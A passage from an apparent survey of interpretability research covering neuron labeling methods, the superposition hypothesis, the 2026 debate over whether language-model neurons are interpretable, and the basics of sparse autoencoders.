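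The same work replaced Broden's human labels with a segmentation model, a network that marks where each of 1,825 concepts appears in any picture. This extended the method to unlabeled images, but the segmentation model's mistakes could now affect the score. A low IoU can also understate how well a neuron detects a concept. One neuron in the study matched airplanes with an IoU of only 0.09, yet a simple threshold on its activation separated airplanes from other objects in ImageNet with 85.6% balanced accuracy.

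### Rotating the axes

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues had cast doubt on the idea of labeling individual neurons. They looked at the images that most activated a single neuron in a layer, then at the images whose activation vectors had the largest component along a random direction in that layer. In both cases the top images seemed to have something in common, for handwritten digits as well as for photographs. They concluded that a layer's meaning lies in its activation space as a whole rather than in its individual neurons.

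Bau and colleagues tested this by rotating the axes of AlexNet's last convolutional layer. They drew a random orthogonal matrix Q, which turns the space without changing any lengths or angles, and replaced the activation vector f(x) with Qf(x). Each new unit is a mixture of all 256 original neurons. The rest of the network, g, can undo the rotation by first applying Qᵀ. Since g(QᵀQf(x)) = g(f(x)), the rotated network gives exactly the same answer for every image.

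Rotation reduced the number of different concepts with a detector by 80%. If meaningful directions were everywhere, it should have replaced one set of detectors with another of about the same size. Partial rotations removed fewer detectors, and the number removed grew with the size of the rotation. Zhou and colleagues repeated the full rotation ten times on each of two versions of AlexNet and found a drop in both. When they retrained the network's upper layers from scratch on the rotated activations, accuracy reached 51.7%, against 51.9% without rotation, so the upper layers could classify images almost as accurately without the original axes.

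The extended paper also helps explain why Szegedy's team saw no difference. The top images for one random mixture consistently showed heads, but its IoU over the whole dataset was lower than that of the best single neuron for heads. A few top images can make a direction look more specific to one concept than it is, as Google's researchers later found with sentences in BERT.

In a blog post about *Network Dissection*, Bau (2017) took the result as a hint that networks were "rediscovering human common sense". The result is good evidence that neurons in such layers are better units of study than random directions, but it doesn't show that they are the best units. In a space with 256 dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any particular direction, so it would miss a concept stored across five neurons just as it misses one stored in a single neuron. The experiment therefore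 can't distinguish a network whose features are neurons from one whose features are other specific directions, some of them close to neurons. Bau and colleagues expected that concepts would often align with combinations of several neurons.

The advantage of neurons also depends on how the network learns. Batch normalization, a common technique that rescales activations during training, sharply reduced the number of detectors while slightly raising accuracy. The group suspected that it lets the network rotate its axes more easily as it learns. The result gives some reason to study MLP neurons in a transformer, but not the axes of the residual stream, which are arbitrary.

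### From single words to formulas

A neuron that detects something outside Broden's vocabulary gets a poor score or a misleading label. Network Dissection labeled one AlexNet neuron "crosswalk" where a person had written "horizontal lines". *Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (Mu and Andreas, 2020) extended the vocabulary by combining its concepts with AND, OR and NOT. Its program starts with single concepts, and at each step it adds one more and keeps the ten formulas with the highest IoU.

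On the last convolutional layer of a ResNet scene classifier, labeling neurons with formulas of up to ten concepts instead of single concepts raised the average IoU from 0.059 to 0.099. For example, Network Dissection had labeled one neuron "bullring", with an IoU of 0.05. A longer formula that included volleyball courts, baseball fields and tennis courts but excluded football fields had an IoU of 0.17.

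Mu and Andreas read the formulas for 128 neurons and judged that 69% described a meaningful combination and that the other 31% were polysemantic. The distinction required human judgment because both kinds of neuron can have formulas with many ORs. For example, the neuron with the formula "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape" detects vertical rails, a feature that these seemingly unrelated concepts share but that Broden does not label.

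They then applied the method to language. Their model, an older recurrent network, read two sentences and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. They described its neurons in terms of 2,000 common words, parts of speech and measures of how many words the sentences shared. Many neurons followed crude rules. One neuron that pushed the model towards "contradiction" fired when the first sentence contained "man" and the second did not.

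In the image classifier, predictions tended to be more accurate when a well-explained neuron was active (a correlation of 0.31), but in the language model they tended to be less accurate (−0.60). Mu and Andreas argue that the language task requires more than short rules about words, so a neuron that such a rule can capture is probably relying on a shortcut. A good explanation score is therefore not evidence that a neuron is doing something sensible. The result also depends on the vocabulary, since a program that can only combine words and parts of speech can only find shallow rules.

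Two later papers refined the method. In *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023) objected that such formulas describe only a neuron's strongest activations, and they searched for a separate formula for each range of activation. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (2025) points out that a search that keeps only a few candidates can miss the best formula, and offers a search that is guaranteed to find it. Both methods still need images with labeled regions, a requirement that *CoSy* (2024), a paper on evaluating descriptions of neurons, lists as a limitation of the approach.

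### Descriptions in free text

In *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (2022), a team that included Bau, Torralba and Andreas dropped the fixed vocabulary. Their program, MILAN, writes a phrase for each neuron. It could describe a neuron that responds to grass near animals but not to other grass, a distinction that Broden has no word for.

MILAN learned from people. The team took about 20,000 neurons from seven vision models and showed three crowdworkers the 15 images that most excited each neuron, with the active regions highlighted. The workers wrote down what the regions had in common. For a new neuron with top images E, MILAN generates candidate descriptions d and picks the one that maximizes

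log p(d | E) − 0.2 log p(d)

The first term is high when a person would be likely to describe these regions with d. The second lowers the score of descriptions that people would give to almost any neuron. Without the second term, the program tends to choose generic captions.

On an AlexNet that MILAN had not seen during training, its descriptions had an average similarity of 0.38 to those written by people, compared with 0.24 for Network Dissection's labels and 0.01 for Mu and Andreas's formulas. The comparison with the formulas is somewhat unfair, because they drew on a smaller vocabulary and a string of ORs probably doesn't resemble a human sentence, however accurate it is.

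The measure of success had also changed. An IoU compares a label with a neuron's activity across a whole dataset, whereas MILAN's score compares its description of 15 images with people's descriptions of the same images. If a neuron also responds to something that doesn't appear in those images, none of the descriptions can account for it, and the score stays high. The team called the comparison a sanity check, not direct evidence that the tool is reliable.

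Some of MILAN's mistakes were obvious, as when it called brass instruments noodle dishes. Others would be hard to notice without the images, as when it described a neuron for dog faces and cupcakes without mentioning the cupcakes. Network Dissection would have counted the cupcakes as active pixels outside the concept, which would have lowered the score. Despite these mistakes, the descriptions helped the team find and delete neurons that responded to writing in the picture, which made a classifier more robust when the writing was misleading.

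### GPT-4 explains GPT-2

OpenAI brought free-text descriptions to language models in May 2023 with *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023). Cammarata and Goh, who had both worked on Circuits, contributed to the paper. Cammarata had the idea of asking GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, to explain neurons, and William Saunders devised the scoring method.

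In the first step, GPT-4 reads passages marked with the neuron's activation on each token and writes a short explanation, such as "names of months". In the second, a simulator, also GPT-4, uses the explanation to predict how strongly the neuron will fire on each token of a passage, without access to the real activations. The third step scores the predictions by their correlation with the real activations. A score of 1 means the predictions rise and fall exactly with the activations, and a score near 0 means the explanation doesn't help predict them.

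The simulator serves the same purpose as the labeled pixels in Broden, since it turns a phrase into a prediction for every position. If the explanation is "names of months" but the neuron also fires on weekdays, the simulator will wrongly predict no activation on "Tuesday" and the score will fall, provided the test passages contain weekdays.

OpenAI published an explanation and a score for every neuron in its older model GPT-2. In its announcement, the company acknowledged that "the vast majority of our explanations score poorly" and that GPT-4's explanations were worse than those written by people. Scores improved when GPT-4 suggested possible counterexamples and revised its explanation after seeing how the neuron responded to them. They also improved with more capable explainer models and with different activation functions in the model being explained.

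A low score is difficult to interpret because the explanation may be wrong, the simulator may have misunderstood it, or the neuron's behaviour may be impossible to describe in a sentence. Network Dissection had a similar problem, because a low IoU could mean that the neuron had no coherent pattern or that Broden had no label for the concept it detected. But a researcher could look at the active image region to see which it was. This is harder with GPT-4's predictions, because they come from another neural network.

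### Do the explanations hold up?

*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) put GPT-4's explanations through two stricter tests. The observational test checks whether the neuron activates on all texts that refer to the concept and on no others. This brings back the two kinds of error that IoU had counted: texts about the concept that don't activate the neuron, and texts about something else that do. The second test is causal. If the neuron carries the concept, changing its activation should change how the model handles that concept.

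Even the highest-confidence explanations failed both tests, with high error rates and little or no causal effect. The high error rates are more damaging, because the explanations are claims about what a neuron fires on. The weak or absent causal effects are less surprising. GPT-4 was given only information about which texts activate a neuron, not how the neuron affects the model's output. A model may also spread a concept over many neurons, in which case changing one will do little even if its label is correct. The MIT group had found large effects on single classes from as few as four neurons, but it had chosen those neurons for their effects rather than their labels.

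These problems persisted when researchers turned from neurons to the features of sparse autoencoders (SAEs). Like a neuron, an SAE feature has an activation on every token, so the explain, simulate and score loop works on it unchanged. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* defines a unit as any scalar function of the network's input, which covers neurons, directions and SAE features. Researchers also trained models specifically for explaining and simulating, and generated several descriptions for each feature and kept the one with the best score.

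One response to the causal objection is to base the description on what a feature does to the model's output, as Ferrando and colleagues did with their blank images. To check the descriptions, they returned to IoU. They used a segmentation model to mark the region that matched each description, then compared it with the region where the feature was active. In Gemma 3, descriptions from the blank image and from the top images had the same average IoU, 0.211. But those from the top images did better when tested with pictures generated from the descriptions, so a description can point to the right part of a picture without naming what activates the feature.

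The way the researchers displayed the top images also affected the descriptions. When a heat map marked the active region, the model named an animal instead of the background for 125 of the 300 features they examined. Blacking out everything outside the active region reduced this number to 23. In Gemma 3, the blacked-out images also gave descriptions with a slightly higher IoU, but pictures generated from those descriptions activated the right feature less reliably. Descriptions were more likely to be good when those from the blank image and the top images agreed, so a second method can serve as a check when no labeled dataset exists.

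### Agents that run their own experiments

The newest systems let an AI agent test its guesses about a neuron before describing it. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) used such agents to describe the MLP neurons of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open language model. Cammarata co-wrote the paper, which returns to the early vision work's position that neurons are good units of study in their own right.

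Goodfire, an interpretability company, tested the descriptions in several ways. A judge model that had read a neuron's description could tell text that activates the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. Descriptions also helped a model write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. In a causal test, the researchers replaced a neuron's activations with simulated ones, which reversed 73% of the damage from removing the neuron that such a replacement could repair.

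The last result is the best answer so far to the finding that GPT-4's explanations had almost no causal effect, although it applies only when the neuron fires strongly. Tigges and colleagues argue that neurons have most of their effect at those times. Setting the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations to zero on each run raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9%. If that holds for other models, the old habit of looking only at the top activations is easier to defend than La Rosa and colleagues' objection suggests.

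The 95% figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because random text rarely comes close to a neuron's subject and even a careless label will produce few false positives. One neuron in the study responds to Colorado and, rarely, to tornadoes. A judge given only the Colorado label would do well against random text, and the test would miss the response to tornadoes. Network Dissection tested each neuron on every labeled image, including the near misses. The Goodfire team did look for rare second roles by tracing which other neurons drive a neuron and which ones use its output. Most neurons had one role or one that clearly dominated, but the team accepts that some are genuinely polysemantic.

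## Polysemantic neurons and the superposition hypothesis

Labeling every neuron makes sense only if most neurons do something a label can describe. In 2020 the Circuits researchers thought many did not. Two examples from InceptionV1 shaped how the field explained such neurons for years afterwards: a neuron that responds to both cats and cars, and a small circuit in which a car detector seems to be spread across dog detectors. The researchers' explanation, superposition, became a main reason much of the field stopped studying neurons in language models. In October 2026 one of the people who had found the circuit argued that they had misread it.

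### The cat neuron and the car circuit

Neuron 4e:55, number 55 in the layer mixed4e, fires for cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Olah and colleagues concluded from its feature visualizations that it was not detecting some subtle property that all three share.

Olah's team reserved the term "polysemantic" for neurons that respond to unrelated things. InceptionV1 has a neuron that detects dog heads facing in any direction. The network builds it by combining two mirrored pathways, one for heads facing left and one for heads facing right. The team counted this as one meaning with several cases, so calling a neuron polysemantic always depended partly on somebody's judgment of which cases are related.

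Polysemantic neurons threatened the plan to understand networks by reading their weights. If a neuron with five meanings feeds another neuron with five meanings, the weight between them covers 25 possible connections, which a researcher can't consider separately. Olah and colleagues hoped that researchers could either "unfold" a trained network into a larger one with pure features or train networks without polysemantic neurons.

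The car circuit seemed to explain where polysemantic neurons come from. It starts in layer mixed4c with a car detector that looks for windows above wheels. The next layer has no dedicated car detector, and the car signal goes to a number of neurons that seem mainly to detect other things, especially dogs.

Olah and colleagues found this striking because the network already had a clean car detector and then mixed it with something else. That counted against the idea that the network had failed to tell cars from dogs. They suggested that the mixing saves neurons for more important tasks, such as distinguishing the hundred or so kinds of dog in ImageNet. If cars and dogs rarely appear in the same picture, a later layer can still determine which was present. They called this superposition. It works because, although a space with n dimensions has room for only n exactly perpendicular directions,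 the number of almost perpendicular ones grows exponentially with n.

A complete example of superposition would show one layer spreading a feature over unrelated neurons and a later layer recovering it. The 2020 essay showed a feature being spread this way and inferred that a later layer recovered it.

### Storing three features in two numbers

In September 2022, a team from Anthropic and Harvard published *Toy Models of Superposition*, which studied when a network would gain from superposition. One circuit in one image classifier could not show this, so the team used networks small enough to understand completely.

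The input to such a network is a list x of n numbers, one for each feature, and most of them are zero. The network compresses the list into a smaller number of values, h = Wx, and then computes a reconstruction, x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b), where b is a list of learned constants. Training reduces the squared difference between x and x′. Each column of the matrix W is the direction in which the network stores one feature.

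A network can store three features in only two values by giving each feature a direction and placing the directions 120 degrees apart, at (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). To read a feature back, it multiplies the stored values by that feature's direction and adds up the results. The total is 1 if the stored values are that feature's own direction and −0.5 if they are either of the other two.

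If only the first feature is present, the network stores (1, 0) and reads back (1, −0.5, −0.5). ReLU replaces the two negative readings with zero, which gives the correct result, (1, 0, 0). If the first two features are present, the network stores the sum of their directions and reads back (0.5, 0.5, −1), which ReLU turns into (0.5, 0.5, 0). The network recovers the right features, but at half their strength. If all three are present, their directions cancel out and the result is (0, 0, 0).

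Whether this arrangement is worthwhile depends on how often features appear together. If each feature is independently either fully present, with probability p, or absent, two features together cause a squared error of 0.5 and three cause an error of 3, so the average error is 1.5p² + 1.5p³. The alternative is to store two features perfectly and always guess p for the third, which gives an average error of p − p². The triangle has a lower average error when p is below one third. At p = 0.05 its error is about a twelfth of the alternative's, while at p = 0.5 it is more than twice as large.

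When features were common, the trained networks stored only the most important ones, each in its own dimension. As features became rarer, the networks stored more of them, in regular arrangements such as opposite pairs, triangles and pentagons. Features are plausibly sparse in language, because any one sentence concerns very few of the things a language model has learned about.

The superposition hypothesis doesn't depend on InceptionV1, and its underlying ideas are older. In the 2000s, mathematicians working on compressed sensing proved that one can recover a long signal from relatively few measurements if most of its entries are zero. Sanjeev Arora and colleagues later found something similar in word vectors, the lists of numbers that pre-transformer language software used to represent words. The vector for "tie" was roughly a weighted sum of vectors for its different senses, such as the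 piece of clothing and the drawn match. Arora's team recovered the senses by assuming that each word's vector combines only a handful of about 2,000 shared directions, in a space with a few hundred dimensions.

Polysemantic neurons are weaker evidence for superposition than they might appear. *Superposition is not "just" neuron polysemanticity* describes three ways a neuron can respond to several things without superposition. The simplest is rotation. If a layer has two neurons and two features, and the features' directions lie at 45 degrees to the neurons' axes, both neurons respond to both features, even though the layer has enough neurons to give each feature its own. A network might also represent features nonlinearly, or combine its neurons in a way that can't be broken down into a list of features.

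### The vision evidence, revisited

Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) that he and much of the field had misread the vision examples. He found the car circuit with Olah in 2019 and now works at Goodfire.

Cammarata disputes the part of the car circuit that the 2020 essay inferred. For the dog neurons to store the car feature, some later neuron would have to combine them in a way that recovers the car, and he says no neuron in InceptionV1 does this. Information about cars must still reach the output, because InceptionV1 has to tell a minivan from a sports car, but in his view the dog neurons don't store it for later use. He now attributes the pattern to ordinary generalization and composition. In composition, several neurons each represent a real property of an object, as a color neuron and a shape neuron together represent a red circle. He also says that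 the car circuit is the only example he ever saw, and that he knows of no other published circuit with the right structure.

Other researchers can check this, because the weights of InceptionV1 are public. If Cammarata is right, the field has lost its only worked example of an image classifier that packs features together to save neurons. One misread circuit does not rule out real examples elsewhere, but six years of interest in superposition should have given researchers plenty of reason to look for them.

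The case against the cat neuron is weaker. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarizing an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that Cammarata now thinks 4e:55 responds to a V shape that cats and cars share. Olah's team had considered and rejected explanations of this kind, and a V shape alone doesn't account for the whiskers, fur and chrome in the neuron's visualizations. Both accounts could be partly right if the neuron first learned to respond to a shape and then to other properties of cats and cars. One could test this by showing the network plain drawings of V shapes, much as the Circuits researchers tested their curve detectors on synthetic curves at many angles.

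Superposition had also seemed to explain why Cammarata and his colleagues found almost no interpretable neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1 when they first studied it. Cammarata now attributes this to the network's architecture, which made the later layers "overflow", and to weak interpretability tools, which made the result look even worse. He retrained the network at the same size and on the same data, but with architectural improvements developed since then to help deep layers learn, and judged 99–100% of the neurons in the last layer easily interpretable.

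Cammarata also trained versions of the improved network across a 300-fold range of sizes. This is a better test of superposition than the 99–100% figure, because the two explanations imply different results. If a network combines unrelated features in the same neurons when it runs out of neurons, the smallest versions should do this most. He found instead that their neurons responded to broader categories. A small network might have one neuron for many kinds of car, while a larger network has separate neurons for specific cars.

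These results rest largely on his own judgment of which neurons are interpretable, and he knew what he was hoping to find. They show that a network like InceptionV1 can do without polysemantic neurons, but they don't by themselves show what the original neurons were doing. Not all improvements to training make neurons easier to interpret, as Bau and colleagues had found with batch normalization. Even so, training a network to be interpretable was one of the two remedies Olah's team had hoped for, and it seems to have worked for this network.

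For the original architecture, Cammarata offers a different explanation, which he calls recursive generalization. A neuron starts by responding to one thing, and during training it extends to related things, which lead to others in turn. One language model neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might think its two main triggers were unrelated. When he retrained InceptionV1 with its original design and followed the least legible neurons he could find, they expanded to neighboring concepts rather than collecting random ones. He traces the idea to a forgotten part of the 2021 work on CLIP's neurons.

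If superposition explains a polysemantic neuron, the things that share it do so only because they rarely interfere with each other, so researchers can learn almost nothing from the combination about how the network works. If the cause is recursive generalization, they can trace how the combination developed. The weakness of this second explanation is that almost any two things can be linked through enough steps. Cats and cars, for example, are both common on suburban driveways. Researchers can guard against inventing such links afterwards by watching a neuron develop during training. It would also help to have people rate how related the real combinations are, mixed in with random combinations from different neurons, without telling them which are which.

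### Neurons in language models

The argument matters more if it extends beyond a 2014 image classifier to language models. Two estimates from 2023 made language model neurons look nearly impossible to interpret. *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* notes that GPT-4's explanations captured more than half of the variation in a neuron's activity for only 5,203 of GPT-2's 307,000 neurons (about 1.7%). In *Towards Monosemanticity*, the median neuron of a small one-layer model scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability.

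In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open language model, Cammarata reports very different figures. About 90% of what he calls neuron poles had one main job, often with small related offshoots, and about another 7% had two related jobs. He and his colleagues did not yet understand the remaining 2–4%.

A pole is one side of a neuron's activation range. InceptionV1's neurons cannot have negative activations, because ReLU sets negative values to zero. In most current language models, a neuron's activation is the product of a gate and a second value that can be positive or negative, so it can be large in either direction. The audit counts the two directions separately because they can serve different functions. This is reasonable, since later layers can respond differently to positive and negative activations, but it also makes the total look cleaner. A neuron with two unrelated functions,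 one in each direction, counts as two clean poles.

The result also depends on how weak an activation has to be before the researcher ignores it. One neuron in the audit responds to the Titanic and, more weakly, to steam engines and other voyages. Another responds to Donald Trump and, more weakly, to his associates and MAGA hats. Cammarata acknowledges that the share of neurons that respond to only one thing changes with such thresholds and with what counts as one thing. He included the figure partly because early readers of the essay felt lost without one.

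The 90% and the 1.7% therefore measure different properties. The older figure is based on whether a short sentence predicts most of a neuron's activity, including weak activations, and the newer one on whether a neuron's main uses belong together. The models, the tools and the people judging the results also changed. Some of the older failures seem to have come from the tools. One tool made the Titanic neuron appear to have unrelated functions because it used only the text before each activation. In the seemingly unrelated cases, the neuron was often detecting that "boat" was about to come next.

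Goodfire published a more detailed study of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B in November 2026. In it, Tigges and colleagues described three ways neurons could have been unworkable as units for interpreting the model. The meaningful units might have been groups of neurons or other directions, each neuron might have fired strongly on too wide a range of inputs to describe briefly, or the descriptions might have been too vague to predict a neuron's activity.

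They grouped the small circuits involving each neuron into "modes", each representing one role the neuron plays, and usually found that one mode dominated. They also included random directions as baselines. Similar comparisons in image classifiers had favored neurons over other directions. Neurons had most of their influence at activations above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd, where the descriptions were also most accurate.

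This approach changes the meaning of "polysemantic". The Goodfire team classifies neurons by what they compute and treats the similarity of the texts that activate them as a secondary question, so a neuron can have one role even if it fires on texts that seem unrelated. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) gives an example from the open model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. One neuron is active for questions about password-cracking software and about the Gospels. In both cases it makes the word "John" more likely, referring to the program John the Ripper in the first and the author of the fourth Gospel in the second. An automated description based on what activates the neuron did not mention John.

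Shone and Dunlap, working in Anthropic's Fellows Program, looked mainly at what neurons add to the model's output. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. This result is harder to reconcile with superposition than a coherent set of activating texts would be. A neuron always adds the same vector to the residual stream, scaled by its activation, so a neuron that stored unrelated features together should often add several of them at once.

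They also found that the neurons involved in recalling a fact generally represented concepts connected to it. One usually has to change many neurons before a model gets a fact wrong, which had seemed to support the idea that models store facts across unrelated neurons. The storage is spread out, but its parts can still be interpreted. Moving neurons' outputs to other layers showed that the outputs keep roughly the same meaning in most of the model, which answers a further worry that each layer might use its own code.

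Goodfire's finding that a model can manage with about 8% of its neuron activations has been harder to generalize. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) repeated the test on 23 open models, measuring how many neurons each needed when allowed the same 2.9% rise in prediction error. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed per token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000 because the larger model has many more neurons. The number also rose in each of the three other families of ordinary models, by a factor of 1.4 to about six.

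Part of the difference comes from the model Goodfire chose. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B is a mixture-of-experts model, which divides each layer's neurons into groups called experts and sends each token to only a few of them. It also has a shared expert that processes every token, which Goodfire left intact. When inneratom-ai included it, the model kept about 18% of its active neurons under Goodfire's rule, or 12% under a rule that ranks all of them together. In two other models of this type, expert neurons looked unusually selective partly because the router, the component that assigns tokens to experts, had already grouped similar tokens. inneratom-ai has not yet tested whether this happens in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B.

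The post's title overstates its results. A model can use 286,000 neurons for a token even if each neuron has a clear function. The results show that such neurons would not make a large model easy to understand, because no one could read that many descriptions for every token in a text.

### Storing features and computing with them

In *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linda Linsefors (2026), who has worked on toy models of superposition, expects the residual stream to store extra features in almost perpendicular directions, but does not expect the MLP neurons to do so. She limits the claim to well-trained models close to full capacity, because a model with spare capacity does not need to compress anything.

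The residual stream has to compress information much more than the MLP layers do. All the MLP layers write to the same stream. At the usual four neurons per dimension in each layer, a model with 32 layers has 128 neurons for every dimension, so their output directions have to overlap. Attention heads and token embeddings take up space in the stream too. The MLP layers are wider and don't have to carry information from one end of the model to the other.

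Linsefors also argues that superposition everywhere would create too much noise. In the example with three features, ReLU removed the false readings when only one feature was present, but two features together left errors that would pass to the next layer. A network could correct some of these errors, but she doubts that doing so would be worthwhile. Her last argument comes from VPD, a Goodfire method for dividing a model's weights into working parts. The method identified fewer active parts in the MLP layers than there are neurons, but there should be more if the model were using its neurons to compute more things than it has neurons.

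The toy model fits this division better than its usual role in the debate suggests. Its ReLU acts on the reconstructed values, not the compressed ones, so the compressed space, like the residual stream, has no privileged basis. The model shows how a network can store more features than it has dimensions. The 2022 paper separately examined whether neurons can also *compute* more functions than there are neurons.

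People usually illustrate that question with facts. To complete "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", a model has to combine "Michael", "Jordan" and "sport" into "basketball". If every such combination needs its own neuron, and the model stores more facts than it has neurons, then some neurons must handle more than one fact. But it is doubtful that each fact needs its own neuron. The neurons that Shone and Dunlap studied each contributed a related concept to many facts, which would let a model store far more facts than it has neurons without mixing unrelated concepts in the same neuron.

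A small model from 2025 appeared to compute 100 ReLU functions with only 50 neurons, which looked like direct evidence for such sharing. *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* found another explanation. The model's noisy residual stream had accidentally mixed the inputs into the training targets, and the model was exploiting this. Its advantage grew with the amount of mixing and vanished when the mixing was removed.

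The case for superposition is thus much stronger for the residual stream than for MLP neurons. Geometry and toy models show that packing many features into fewer dimensions is possible and worthwhile when features are rare, and the word vectors of Arora's team suggest that language software does this in practice. None of this evidence came from vision. The claim that individual neurons hold arbitrary mixtures was based on 4e:55, the car circuit, and the many language model neurons that researchers could not explain. Cammarata's essay directly challenges the vision evidence. The language evidence has weakened as descriptions of neurons have improved, although even Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

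Researchers at Anthropic were still working from the stronger version of the hypothesis shortly before the essay appeared. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (August 2026), Turner, Wu and Batson described neurons as polysemantic and superposition as a way for models to represent more circuits. But they pointed out that even a perfect set of features would have to communicate through the narrow residual stream, which creates misleading connections known as interference weights. This problem would remain even if every neuron turned out to be monosemantic.

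*Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) measures superposition by estimating how many features a layer effectively represents. The estimate comes from the entropy of a sparse autoencoder's activations, or how widely the activity spreads over the items in its dictionary, so it depends on the quality of that dictionary. A sparse autoencoder rewrites a layer in terms of many more items than the layer has neurons, so using one to settle the dispute assumes part of what the two sides disagree about. The autoencoder could split a broad neuron for cars into many separate features for kinds of car, whether or not the model ever distinguishes between them.

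### How researchers received the essay

The essay spread quickly. *Media Monitor* reports that one researcher called it a major moment in the history of science and another called it the most important AI paper of the year. Neel Nanda, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, found the work interesting but did not think it changed the overall picture of the field much. Chris Potts of Stanford University considered the essay little more than a hunch that did not make the underlying problems any easier.

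Potts's first complaint was fair in October, when the essay offered preliminary audits and described itself as a working hypothesis. Goodfire's November study partly answers it with causal tests and predictions about a modern model. Potts's second complaint is harder to answer because describing each neuron does not explain how hundreds of thousands of them work together. Cammarata himself accepts that it is still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

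Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that works on AI alignment theory, objected that the essay gives the public an unrealistic view of the field. He estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of top models. His estimate is compatible with the finding that most neurons have one main function, because knowing what each neuron does doesn't explain the computations they perform together. The Circuits researchers had always intended to explain whole computations. Cammarata has acknowledged that some readers took his claims too far.

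The evidence also comes from open-weight models. Cammarata reports similar results for open models with up to trillions of parameters, such as Kimi K3. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) points out that nobody outside the leading laboratories knows whether the methods work on those laboratories' unpublished architectures, but expects at least some of the work to transfer.

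Goodfire has a commercial interest in the answer, since interpretability is its business and legible neurons would make its methods more valuable. According to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*, OpenAI discussed acquiring or partnering with Goodfire, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, took a particular interest in Cammarata's work. Goodfire's commercial interest is a good reason for outsiders to check the 90% figure, and inneratom-ai plans a labeling study to do so. Shone and Dunlap's results already provide some outside support. They worked at Anthropic, which had spent years developing methods that assume neurons are the wrong unit to study.

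## Sparse autoencoders, the method built on superposition

If neurons are the wrong units for interpreting a network, researchers need to find better ones. In 2020 Olah's team hoped to "unfold" a trained network into a larger one in which every neuron has a single meaning. The sparse autoencoder (SAE) does something close to this, one layer at a time. It is a second, simpler network that rewrites a layer's activations as a sum of a few items from a long learned list, called a dictionary.

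Olah's team had also considered training networks without polysemantic neurons. Anthropic's researchers tried this and gave up, as *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) explains. They trained models in which only one neuron could be active at a time, which rules out superposition, but the neurons were still polysemantic.

A small example shows why a neuron can end up with two meanings. Suppose a text always contains exactly one of four equally common features, each feature predicts a different next token, and the model has a single neuron that is either on or off. If the neuron fires only for the first feature, the model predicts the next token with certainty a quarter of the time and otherwise splits its probability evenly among three tokens, for an average loss of ¾ × ln 3, or about 0.82. If it fires for the first two features, the model always splits its probability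 between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. Training therefore favors the neuron that fires for two features. The example doesn't determine which features will share a neuron, but in Cammarata's later experiments with InceptionV1, small networks grouped related things.

### Encoder, decoder and loss

Let x be the list of activations in one layer for one token. The SAE's encoder computes how active each dictionary item i is:

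f_i(x) = ReLU(w_i · (x − b) + c_i)

The weights w_i measure how well x matches the item, b is a learned baseline, and a negative c_i acts as a threshold that the match has to exceed. The decoder then rebuilds the activations:

x̂ = b + Σ f_i(x) d_i

Each d_i is a direction in the layer, with length 1. Researchers usually call the items SAE features, and there are usually many more of them than the layer has neurons. Training adjusts all these numbers to minimize

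‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ f_i(x)

The first term is the squared reconstruction error, which keeps the rewritten activations close to the originals. It isn't enough by itself, because a dictionary with two items per neuron, one for positive and one for negative values, could rebuild every x perfectly and reveal nothing new. The second term, the sparsity penalty, grows with the total activity of the items, so training pushes the SAE toward descriptions that use few of them. The constant λ sets how much error is acceptable in exchange for a sparser description. The superposition hypothesis justifies this penalty because, if features are rare, the correct description of any one token should be short.

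The penalty also shrinks activations below the values that would best rebuild x. If a single item with activation a would rebuild x exactly, giving it activation f instead produces a loss of (a − f)² + λf, which is lowest at f = a − λ/2. With λ = 0.2, an activation of 1 shrinks to 0.9, and any activation below 0.1 becomes zero. Many later SAEs avoid this by dropping the penalty and keeping only the k most active items on each token, a rule known as TopK.

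Bricken's team preferred the simple encoder to more powerful algorithms for finding such dictionaries. It could process billions of examples, and the team worried that a stronger algorithm might extract information that the model cannot use. An SAE's encoder is built much like an MLP layer, so it should be about as good as the model at separating overlapping features.

### Sparse dictionaries before transformers

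The method began with images. In 1996 the neuroscientists Bruno Olshausen and David Field trained a dictionary of elements to rebuild small patches of natural photographs, using only a few elements for each patch. The elements became short edges at various positions and angles, similar to the edges that cells in the brain's visual cortex respond to.

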